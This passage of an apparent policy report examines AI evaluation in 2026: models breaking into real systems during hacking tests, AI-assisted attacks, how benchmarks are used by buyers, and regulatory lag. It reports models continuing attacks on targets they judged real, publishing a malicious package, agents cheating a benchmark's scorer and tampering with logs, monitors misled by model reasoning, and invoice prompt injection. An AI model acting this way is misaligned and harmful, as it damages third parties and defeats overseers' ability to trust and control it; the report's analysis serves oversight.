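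| Developer | Models | How they reached the internet | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype | Exploited an unknown flaw in the test environment's software | Broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an internal research model | A configuration error at a testing partner | Entered real systems in four separate incidents |
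| Meta | Muse Spark | A configuration error at a testing partner | Exploited a flaw in another company's system |
| Google | Gemini | A configuration error at a testing partner | Entered three companies' systems |

OpenAI's models were taking the ExploitGym benchmark with most of their refusals switched off. OpenAI (2026) says the models used a lot of computing power to find a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and took them from its production database. The attack combined stolen passwords with previously unknown software flaws, and Hugging Face detected and stopped it.

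Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and reported its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access. In one exercise, the invented target had the same name as a real company. Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of customer or business data. It wrote in its reasoning each time that the system was real, but continued the attack.

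Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used passwords from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then dismissed the possibility that the internet was real, partly because the computers' calendars showed 2026.

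Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Meta said the testing company, Irregular, had left the connection open by mistake (Willison, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Google was one of the few leading developers that had not reported such a lapse until its case came out in September (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Irregular had also run Google's test, in May, and Gemini reportedly retrieved no information from the three companies (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

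Irregular was also Anthropic's partner in the runs that went wrong. Because the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google share a tester and a similar mistake, they aren't independent evidence of how often models do this. They do show that models from several developers will attack real systems when a hacking exercise leaves them a route. In AISI's test of Mythos 5, by contrast, the testers gave the model internet access on purpose, and it took 17 unauthorised actions.

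### What earlier tests had indicated

Tests of hacking ability had given fair warning. AISI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long, multi-step attacks on simulated networks, and OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face breach that such abilities carry over to real systems. But in the three incidents that Anthropic first reported, its models used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. A much weaker hacker could have done the same, so higher scores on exploit-building tests would have been little help in predicting these incidents.

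The models' behaviour was what mattered, and Anthropic acknowledges that its audits of behaviour before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Earlier system cards had described milder cases of recklessness, including one in which Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer for users' passwords. However, the company had never run a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted targets.

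A decision during the training of Mythos 5 shows how a small change in a score can hide a large change in risk. Anthropic trained one version with extra exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and one without them. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more useful, and Anthropic released it. The company now says that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad conduct.

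Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents was also too favourable. In July it regarded them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, and noted that its newest model had stopped once it recognised a real target. In September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts, it blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The newest model stopped again in only about 5.5% of reruns from the point where it had originally stopped, so its good behaviour the first time may have been luck.

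The company has since built a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lies outside the permitted targets. The company counts how often a model does something severely harmful, such as publishing a malicious package, faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 33% for its successor Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 was therefore less dangerous than Mythos 5 in this exercise, although it is the more capable model.

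An automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour in these runs, and the models did serious harm only when they correctly noted in their reasoning that some part of the situation was fake. The percentages are therefore not accident rates. The ranking of the models also changes with the scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did something severely harmful in 27% of the hacking runs, far less often than Mythos 5. But in a separate test of whether models try to break out of a closed environment, it tried in 70% of runs, more often than any other model.

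Real incidents were much rarer. The three that Anthropic found in July involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In August the company found a fourth in transcripts its first search had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Even at one in 23,500, ten million runs would produce about 425 break-ins. That rate wouldn't hold for ordinary customers, who use versions with safeguards and mostly don't ask a model to attack anything.

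Anthropic tested those safeguards on the transcripts of the first three incidents. Claude Fable 5's filters against hacking would have blocked all three, and a feature of Anthropic's coding product that blocks dangerous actions would have stopped two. An AI monitor that reads transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, apparently because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Estimating how much safeguards reduce risk therefore requires separate tests with the model they are supposed to control.

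### Attacks with AI help

Evidence about deliberate misuse comes from investigators and security agencies. In May 2026 Google reported the first case it had found of attackers using AI to build an exploit for an unknown software flaw. Google didn't name the model but didn't believe it was Mythos or Gemini, according to eWeek's *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow*. Only about 40 organisations had access to Mythos, the strongest model, at the time, but that restriction had not kept this ability from attackers.

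In September Google described an attacker, probably motivated by money, who compromised thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built a team of agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The agents fixed technical problems without an operator. A test of the chatbot alone would not have measured what the team could do.

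Early in November, the UK's NCSC pointed to a surge in software flaws that companies were finding and fixing, including more than a thousand in one month in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting flaws. Three weeks later the agency announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which doesn't contradict the earlier report because those attacks used familiar weaknesses.

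The attackers paired automated hacking tools, most prominently one that Martin names as Artex, with cheap open models or resold access. A typical attacker gained no new capability from these tools, which might suggest that *p*₁ − *p*₀ was close to zero and the added harm was too. But the simple formula treats the number of attempts as fixed. If cheap AI raises it from *N*₀ to *N*₁, the number of extra successes is

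*N*₁*p*₁ − *N*₀*p*₀ = *N*₀(*p*₁ − *p*₀) + (*N*₁ − *N*₀)*p*₁

Suppose a criminal group makes 1,000 attempts a year and 2% succeed. If AI lets the group make 5,000 attempts with the same success rate, its successes rise from 20 to 100, although a test of skill would show no improvement. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts this kind of change, in which AI makes hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

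The evidence from attacks also has weaknesses. "A marked rise" is not a number, so it can't supply a value for *N*₁. The increase may look larger than it is if organisations are getting better at recognising AI-assisted attacks, or smaller if some attacks go undetected. Investigators see an attack only after it has happened, so this evidence can help correct a risk assessment made at release but can't replace it.

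### Whether scores exaggerate danger or miss it

Many sceptics think scores exaggerate danger because real tasks are harder than tests. The laboratory trial, METR's first study and the Remote Labor Index's early results all support this view. In each, models that did well on benchmarks were much less useful to people or clients than their scores suggested.

That evidence is strongest for hands-on work. Written advice, however good, doesn't give a novice steady technique or materials, so a gap between knowledge tests and laboratory results could persist even as models improve. For work on a computer, newer results have weakened the evidence. The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen about 16-fold, METR now thinks AI probably speeds developers up, and models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. The laboratory result is also too imprecise to rule out a substantial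 benefit from the 2025 models, let alone from current ones.

Critics of capability tests argue that scores miss danger because harm depends on conduct, access and scale. The 2026 incidents support their point about conduct, since Anthropic's models did damage with simple techniques after passing audits that should have caught such behaviour. The NCSC's findings support their points about access and scale. Defenders of the tests can reply that the models in the incidents had been told to hack and had their safeguards turned off, and that the known damage was limited. They can also point to the Hugging Face breach, where ability mattered because a weaker model could not have found an unknown flaw and escaped.

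The two views are compatible, since one concerns the chance that an attempt succeeds and the other the number of attempts and what a model does unprompted. A single score can overstate how much a model helps a novice and also fail to measure how many criminals can now afford that help. In hacking, what scores leave out is the more serious problem, judging by the evidence from late 2026. Attacks have increased with tools that add no new skill, and models have attacked real targets that nobody chose. In biology the answer is less clear. The trial is a good reason to doubt that a high virology score makes a novice dangerous, but an attack could be so severe that even a small increase in the success rate would matter.

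A regulator can't correct for the difference between tests and reality by taking a fixed amount off every score, because the right correction varies with the kind of harm and, for digital work, has changed within a year. Measuring it again is also slow. The laboratory trial took eight weeks of sessions, and its results appeared six months later. If it were repeated now, developers would probably replace the tested models before the results came out.

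## How business customers, insurers and the public read published scores

A business customer has an advantage over a regulator because it can test a model on the work it wants done. Suppose a company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month and wants a model to read them, enter them in its accounts and prepare the payments. It would typically compare public scores and system cards, send a questionnaire to the model providers on its shortlist, run its own trial, decide what the model may do without a person's approval, and monitor the results. Public scores matter most at the start, when the company has many models to choose from and no results of its own.

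### How much weight buyers give public scores

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, found that companies increasingly used outside benchmarks as a first filter but still ran their own trials. One executive told them, "It's hard to pick without really trialing things and getting employee feedback." Another said most models now did most tasks well enough, so price had become more important.

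The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which published the survey, had a financial interest in the answer. The survey's example of an outside benchmark was LM Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. *Investing in LMArena* (Midha, 2025) had announced the firm's investment in it thirteen days before the survey came out.

For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. A low score could stop a company from deploying a model, but a high score was not enough to get it deployed. This makes sense because a model that fails easy general tasks will probably fail the company's tasks too, whereas success on general tasks is much weaker evidence that it can do the company's tasks. People in product and policy jobs often found even their own organisations' benchmarks inadequate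 for a final decision.

Many teams have no formal benchmark. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 teams that were running or piloting AI agents. Fifteen relied on user feedback, monitoring and live comparisons between versions instead of a fixed set of test tasks. Engineers generally tried the strongest models they could get and chose between them based on results on their own work. In a separate survey of deployed agents, 74% of respondents relied on people to check the output, but only 31 answered that question.

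Other surveys come from companies with something to sell. Dataiku, a software company, reports that 93% of 600 chief information officers think different models suit different uses. Sierra Ventures' *How Are CXOs Actually Using AI in 2026?* describes evaluation tools as among the most improvised parts of companies' AI systems, and generic benchmarks as "meaningless" for specialised tasks. None of these studies tracked purchases to see whether a higher score changed which model a company bought. The evidence therefore suggests that companies generally use scores to help shortlist models and trials to help choose between them, but it doesn't show how much a score is worth to a supplier.

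### A bank researcher's method for weighting benchmarks

Even a large bank can't try every model. Before its staff can run an internal test, the supplier has to pass security, data-handling and other checks, according to Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*. Hudson, who works at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, therefore built a screening method from 452 public benchmarks and the published scores of 288 models. The paper describes research and not necessarily how the bank buys its models. Each benchmark gets a weight:

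*w* = discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination is the spread of the ten best scores among models released in the past 12 months, so a saturated test gets almost no weight. Coverage is the share of recent models that have a published score on the test. Recency is higher if the newest models have scores on it. Each factor runs from 0 to 1. A test that separates the leaders well (0.9) but has scores from few models (0.2), most of them older (0.3), gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054.

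The method then treats every benchmark as a series of matches between pairs of models. The winner of a match gains rating points, as in chess, and the benchmark's weight limits how many. If the two models have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points on a benchmark with a weight of 1, but less than one point on the benchmark with a weight of 0.054. Hudson calculates ratings for different kinds of work, such as processing information, and combines them into ratings for 38 areas of banking, such as payments or compliance.

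This phases out exhausted tests without anyone having to maintain a list, but giving every benchmark equal weight produced much the same order of models, with a rank correlation of about 0.91. A win by 0.1 points also counts as much as a win by 20, so chance differences between nearly equal models affect the ratings. Specialised compliance tests get low weights because few developers report them, although a bank may need them most. Seventeen of the 41 kinds of work in the scheme, including negotiation and staffing, have no public benchmark. Hudson recommends using the ratings to draw up a shortlist, then running a purpose-built trial to choose from it.

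### What a general score leaves out

A benchmark tests a model in the developer's or tester's setup, but the invoice company will connect it to its own accounting software and feed it scanned documents in dozens of layouts. Several of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had trouble fitting agents into older systems with existing security rules. The published score may also come from a version with different safeguards. A customer for Claude Fable 5.2, for example, should ask whether a given result came from Fable or from its less protected counterpart, Claude Mythos 5.2. The customer can include that question in its supplier questionnaire and also ask where its data goes, how long the current version will stay available and how much notice the supplier gives of changes.

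An average score also counts every mistake equally, although paying €50,000 into the wrong account is much worse than misreading an invoice date. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 30 models for the City of Amsterdam and found that models with many correct answers were not necessarily good at flagging questions they couldn't answer. For payments, a model that flags an unreadable account number is safer than one that guesses, even if the guesses are usually right.

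Customers can learn little from general scores about leaks or manipulated inputs. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. A model with a high mathematics or coding score might still reveal one supplier's prices to another. An attacker could also hide an instruction in an invoice to change the account number, a technique called prompt injection. In July 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a shared benchmark for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. It would measure how much damage a jailbreak leads to, instead of only whether one is possible. That would help customers compare models, but the damage at a particular company would still depend on what it lets the model do.

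Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the related argument in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026). The invoice company could let the model prepare payments but not send them, and have a person confirm every change of account number by phone. These controls would limit the damage whatever the model's scores are. Microsoft sells software for managing such access, so it benefits if companies agree, but incidents in 2026 in which models broke into real systems during tests independently support the argument. The comparison with staff is imperfect because every copy of a model has the same blind spots, whereas employees'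 blind spots differ, so an invoice that fools the model once could fool it thousands of times.

### What a clean trial shows

Suppose the company tries the model on 300 invoices and finds no serious failure. If the true failure rate is *p* and failures are independent, the chance of such a clean trial is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

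(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/300 = 1%

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. At 10,000 invoices a month, a 1% failure rate would mean 100 serious failures a month. The true number may be far lower, but a test of this size can't show that.

| Invoices tried without a serious failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 invoices |
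|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 300 |
| 300 | about 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 1 |

If a serious failure costs €2,000 on average, the 300-invoice trial does not rule out losses of €200,000 a month. The company can pay for a much larger trial or keep a person checking the payments where a mistake would cost the most. The second option is usually cheaper, which may be why 68% of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed take no more than ten steps before a person intervenes.

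The 1% limit also holds only if reviewers notice every serious failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to about 2%. The 300 invoices must also be a random sample of the real ones, which may include too few dangerous cases to test them well. If 5% of invoices give a new bank account for a supplier, the trial contains only about 15 of them. Even with no failures in those 15, the failure rate on such invoices could be as high as 18%, or 90 failures among the 500 such invoices that arrive each month. The company should therefore test many more of them and calculate a separate limit. No random sample is enough to test for attacks, because an attacker keeps looking for an invoice that works.

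### When the supplier replaces the model

Suppose the model has processed 60,000 invoices in six months without a serious failure. By the rule of three, its failure rate is at most about 0.005%, or one failure every two months. If the supplier then replaces it with a new version, that record describes a model the company no longer uses. If the company repeats the 300-invoice trial without a serious failure, it can conclude only that the new version's failure rate is at most about 1%, a limit 200 times higher.

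The trial is still necessary for a new version, even though its public scores may well be better. Suppose the old version made 12 mistakes in the trial, all minor, and the new one makes six, one of which sends money to the wrong account. The new version has a better average score but is worse for this job. Pan and colleagues describe a team that had to keep an older model running beside its replacement because the newer one broke existing workflows. Similarly, buyers surveyed by Wang and colleagues hesitated to switch because they had tuned pages of instructions to one supplier's model.

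The repeat trial should include both the old invoices, so that staff can compare the two versions case by case, and new ones, because the company may have tuned its instructions to the old set. A new version that fails seriously on 0.5% of invoices still has a 22% chance of getting through 300 without such a failure, and would then cause about 50 serious failures a month. A careful company would therefore start the new version on a small share of its invoices and restore the checks it had relaxed for the old one.

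This only works if the company knows about the change. Suppliers host most leading models on their own computers and can alter the model, its filters or its hidden instructions without changing the product name. Customers can ask for a fixed, dated version where the supplier offers one, and for notice before it is withdrawn. They can also regularly test the model on invoices with known answers. If a model normally gets 95% right, staff could test it on 50 invoices each time and investigate if six or more are wrong. If accuracy fell to 85%, each test would have about a 78% chance of catching the drop. If nothing had changed, about 4% of tests would raise a false alarm. Fifty invoices are far too few to show whether rare, serious failures have increased, so staff also need to review a sample of real payments. In some businesses, even that feedback comes late. One team told Pan and colleagues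 that it learned of its AI insurance agent's errors only through later financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

### What supervisors, standards bodies and insurers ask for

Bank supervisors have long expected banks to check the statistical models they use for lending and other decisions. In April 2026 three US agencies updated that advice in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It recommends that banks test a model before first use, compare its output with what later happens, monitor it as conditions change and have independent experts challenge it. This also applies to models bought from a supplier, even if the supplier keeps the code and data secret. The guidance mentions "benchmarking to other models", which means comparing one model's design or output with another's, not citing a score from a public leaderboard.

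All of this would suit the invoice company, but the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It also isn't enforceable. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, promised in *Model Risk Management* (2026) to request information on banks' use of AI. American Banker complained that the guidance left bankers to work out many of the questions about agents on their own.

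Supervisors have since begun to fill the gap. In September a group representing state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In November the OCC announced a framework for examining how banks use what it calls "super intelligence" in everyday business, including payments and credit decisions (OCC, 2026, *Super Intelligence*). The framework has separate sections on permitted uses, suppliers, testing, performance monitoring and independent challenge. A bank with only a system card to show examiners would have little to offer under most of those headings.

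Standards bodies also focus on how a company manages AI. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and its 2024 supplement on generative AI warns against judging a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers risk assessment, suppliers and monitoring. Auditors can certify that a company has the management process the standard requires, but this doesn't show that its model is accurate. Neither NIST nor ISO sets a benchmark score that makes a model acceptable.

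There is much less public evidence about insurers. American Banker cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard policies leave significant gaps. The rise is measured from a low base, because there were few generative AI products to sue over in 2021. In January 2026 the data company Verisk added optional exclusions for generative AI to the standard liability wordings it supplies to American insurers. A company that relies on an ordinary liability policy therefore needs to check whether its insurer has included one.

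Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla, which works with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, introduced a policy in 2025 that can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This makes test results for the customer's own system part of an insurance contract. Underwriters rarely publish their pricing methods, so it is unknown how much they consider public scores.

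### How scores reach the public

Most people see these scores in launch announcements, rankings and headlines, which leave out much of what a buyer would ask. Fortune (2025) described a cycle in which a new model becomes "AI champion" every few months on scores that rarely reflect business needs. When GPT-6 Astra saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, QbitAI announced in a headline that the last high wall of AI mathematics had fallen, although the model had failed on nearly all the open Erdős problems at the start of that month. Yellow's headline about Claude Mythos completing AISI's simulated attack gave the number of attempts but omitted that nobody was defending the network.

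Even accurate percentages are easy to misread. Although a rise from 90% to 95% looks small, it halves the number of mistakes, provided the remaining ones are the model's and not faults in the test. Claude Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index covers only a sample of freelance projects, but it is easy to mistake for the share of remote jobs the model could take over.

Hardly anyone has studied how ordinary readers understand published scores. The nearest evidence comes from Samson and colleagues, who interviewed 18 Amsterdam city employees who work with AI, from data scientists to policymakers. The employees struggled to connect a score with what a model would do for them, and even technical staff didn't know prominent benchmarks such as MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Yet they said that seeing raw scores would make them more likely to pick the highest-scoring model. They might then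 overlook a model that was just as good in practice and cheaper or less biased.

Computer scientists are not much better informed. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight researchers, five of whom had known little or nothing about AI leaderboards. The researchers generally distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide, and seven chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues. If those colleagues got their opinions from a leaderboard, its influence would be larger than people realise, but eight interviews are too few to show whether this happens. Neither study shows how newspaper readers without technical jobs would react to published scores.

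Better explanations of scores help only up to a point. McGregor and colleagues consider a benchmark unreliable for anyone who can't understand its results, and list 57 ways benchmarks can mislead users. When five of the researchers separately checked one benchmark's documentation for 196 possible safeguards against such problems, all five agreed on only 117 of them. If specialists disagree that often about what the documentation shows, a buyer with only a few hours to read it will miss things.

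Amsterdam's public overview replaces raw scores with ratings from 1 to 5 and shows cost, energy use and bias beside them. This makes it harder to choose a model based on a single number, but two nearly equal models can get different ratings if their scores fall on either side of the boundary between two ratings.

### When developers stop reporting a test

Developers usually stop reporting a test once their best models score close to its maximum. This spares readers an uninformative number, but it can also remove the only test on which the leading models can be compared with others. Agarwal and Jain (2026) had this problem when they compared Indian models with four leading ones, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*. The best Indian model, Sarvam-105B, scored 90.6 on MMLU, but none of the four leading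 developers still reported that test.

Sarvam-105B scored 81.7 on MMLU-Pro, a harder test, and Claude Opus 5 scored 91.6. A reader who confused the two similarly named tests might compare that 91.6 with Sarvam-105B's 90.6 on the easier one and conclude that the models are almost equal. The gap was much wider on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, at 11.2 to 64.7 with tools.

A missing score is also easy to mistake for a bad one. Of the 12 organisations that India's government supports to build such models, ten had published no standard results in the areas that Agarwal and Jain examined. Some had not released a model yet, and others may have tested theirs without publishing the results. Missing scores from leading developers are also hard to interpret, because a developer may drop a test when it is saturated, when it costs too much to run or when a rival does better on it. Developers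 could reduce the confusion by explaining why they are dropping a test and reporting its results alongside those of its replacement for one or two releases.

### The case for public scores

Despite these faults, public scores are free to read, whereas running a difficult test privately can be expensive. A small company that can afford to try only two or three models can use the scores to choose which ones, and its alternatives are often a supplier's sales pitch or a colleague's recommendation. Scores from the same test under the same conditions also let a buyer compare suppliers it has no contract with. Hudson suggests using them to choose a backup from another supplier in case the company's main model becomes unavailable.

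Outsiders can also examine public scores, which is how researchers found the inflated rankings on Chatbot Arena and the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified. A company's own trial may contain similar mistakes, such as reviewers approving an invoice because the model sounds confident, but outsiders won't see them.

That openness would be more useful if rankings included the information buyers need. Seven of the eight researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed wanted leaderboards to show what a model costs to use. A score would be more useful to the invoice company if it came with the price per task, the exact model version and the number of attempts, since a model that needs five tries to read an invoice costs more and gives staff five answers to check.

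## What happens to oversight when results are out of date

A company that uses a model to read invoices can repeat its trial in a few days when the supplier changes the model, but regulators and outside evaluators need weeks or months to gather evidence. In 2026, leading developers often released the next model before that evidence was ready, so officials had to rely on results for an older model or on whatever the developer chose to report.

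### How long evidence takes, and how long a model stays new

Anthropic's releases in 2026 show the problem clearly. The table leaves out the Opus models that the company released after February.

| 2026 | Anthropic's new model | Evidence and oversight |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Results of the novice biology trial appear, for models from 2025 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | AISI reports its hacking results |
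| June | Claude Mythos 5 | President Trump orders a classified hacking benchmark |
| July | – | Anthropic discloses three break-ins by its models during tests |
| August | – | The EU's enforcement powers begin; Anthropic finds a fourth break-in |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic revises its explanation of the break-ins |
| October | – | The European Commission asks Anthropic about the break-ins |
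| November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | METR's study of Anthropic's research pace covers the period up to October |
| December | – | The Commission is still assessing Anthropic's replies |

That is a new model about every ten weeks. By the time the Commission was assessing the replies, Mythos 5, one of the models that had broken into real systems, already had two successors. The next table compares this pace with the time various procedures take. Its figure of 20 business days is the EU Code's example of enough time for an evaluation, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the American limit.

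| Procedure | Time | New models in that time |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluation, in the EU Code's example | 20 business days | 0.4 |
| US government access before release to trusted partners | up to 30 days | 0.4 |
| METR's study of Anthropic's research pace | 11 weeks | 1.1 |
| Regular update of a Model Report under the Code | every 6 months | 2.6 |
| Novice biology trial, from first session to results | about 8 months | 3.5 |
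| Review of a company's safety framework under the Code | every 12 months | 5.2 |

The two shortest procedures fit between releases, although one after the other they would take 58 of about 70 days.

How often an authority tests can matter more than how fast it tests. Suppose it examines the best available models every *R* weeks and needs *L* weeks to produce results. Just before the next results arrive, its latest evidence is *L* + *R* weeks old. With a four-week test every 26 weeks, that is 30 weeks, or three Anthropic releases. Halving the test's length only reduces this to 28 weeks, while testing twice as often reduces it to 17. For the biology trial, most of the delay came after the last session, so publishing the main result early would have saved more time than shortening the experiment.

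### Expiry dates and repeat tests

An old result can falsely reassure people. Claude Mythos Preview at first failed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial control systems, but a later version solved it. A power station operator who had read only the first result would have thought that no model could solve it.

Old results can also cause false alarm. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1. Anyone who judged the newer model by the older one's result would have overestimated that rate by a factor of about 2.5.

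An expiry date would force someone to repeat the test or stop relying on it. The date could depend on how far the result was from the level that would cause concern. If ability doubles every *d* months and the dangerous level is *m* times the measured one, models reach that level after

*t* = *d* × log₂ *m*

months. Suppose the best available model can complete attacks that take an expert three hours, and a regulator is concerned about attacks that take 12. At AISI's February estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, the reassurance lasts 9.4 months. If weak elicitation hid half of the model's ability, it lasts only 4.7 months. Since the newest models had already exceeded that trend, a cautious regulator would choose a still earlier date.

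The EU Code's six-monthly reports and Anthropic's regular risk reports already work a little like this. The cost of repeating the tests varies widely. Running FrontierMath Erdős costs about $20,000 per model, whereas repeating the biology trial would mean recruiting about 150 more novices.

Expiry dates could fail if testers repeat a saturated test, one on which models already score near the maximum, because the result would have a recent date but provide no new information. A result should also expire early if a new version of the model comes out or the model gets a new set of tools.

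It makes sense for reassuring results to expire automatically, and for alarming ones to stand until someone shows that they no longer apply. A developer with an alarming result has a strong reason to pay for a new test, because a better result could get restrictions on its product lifted, but it has no such reason to repeat a test that was reassuring.

### Revising thresholds

Repeating a test doesn't help if the rule based on its result no longer separates models that need attention from those that don't. Anthropic has already replaced its old threshold for AI research. The EU's computing threshold may soon need replacing too, and the AI Act allows the Commission to amend it without a new law.

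Revising a threshold takes little work compared with building new tests, but it makes models harder to compare over time. Whoever revises the threshold may also loosen it, as Anthropic did with the error limit in its virus study. Reporting each new model against both the old and new thresholds for a while would let outsiders see what difference the change made.

The Next Web reports that the American threshold for hacking ability is classified so officials can adjust it quickly as models improve. But if the number of covered models fell, the public couldn't tell whether models had become less dangerous or officials had raised the threshold.

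The scope of a law can also become outdated. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that this assumes a finished, static product, whereas one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype. Illinois lists "development" among the activities that trigger its law, but the main disclosure duties in the American state laws still begin at deployment. According to Huxiu, those laws reach the training process only indirectly, through assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits.

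### Checking what developers report

Regulators get most of their information about frontier models from the companies that build them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

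President Trump asked leading companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They found that about 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face, whereas earlier accounts had assumed one or two (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised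 message board.

The investigation also cast doubt on scores from those test runs. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings, reports that the agents developed a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. They then worked together for days to make the scoring software accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. A regulator who saw only a final score could not have known how the agents obtained it.

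The audit focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant, although the agents had been leaving each other notes since May. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's team noticed unusual communication during tests that month and let training continue. The investigators also had little time. Reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take about 194 hours, but three people working eight hours a day for six days have only 144, so investigators in that position have to rely on samples or use AI to sort the material. Wijk and colleagues write that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. At Anthropic, by contrast, METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

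Longer audits cost more and arrive later. At Anthropic's pace, a company would release five models for every yearly audit. Qualified auditors are also scarce. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lets a developer skip external evaluation if it can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator, so a shortage of evaluators weakens the requirement. A bad audit can be worse than none if the company chooses the questions and then cites the auditor's name as reassurance.

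Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI accuses the three of a "breach of trust" and says an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information. It denies firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he heard that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he says talking to METR was part of his job.

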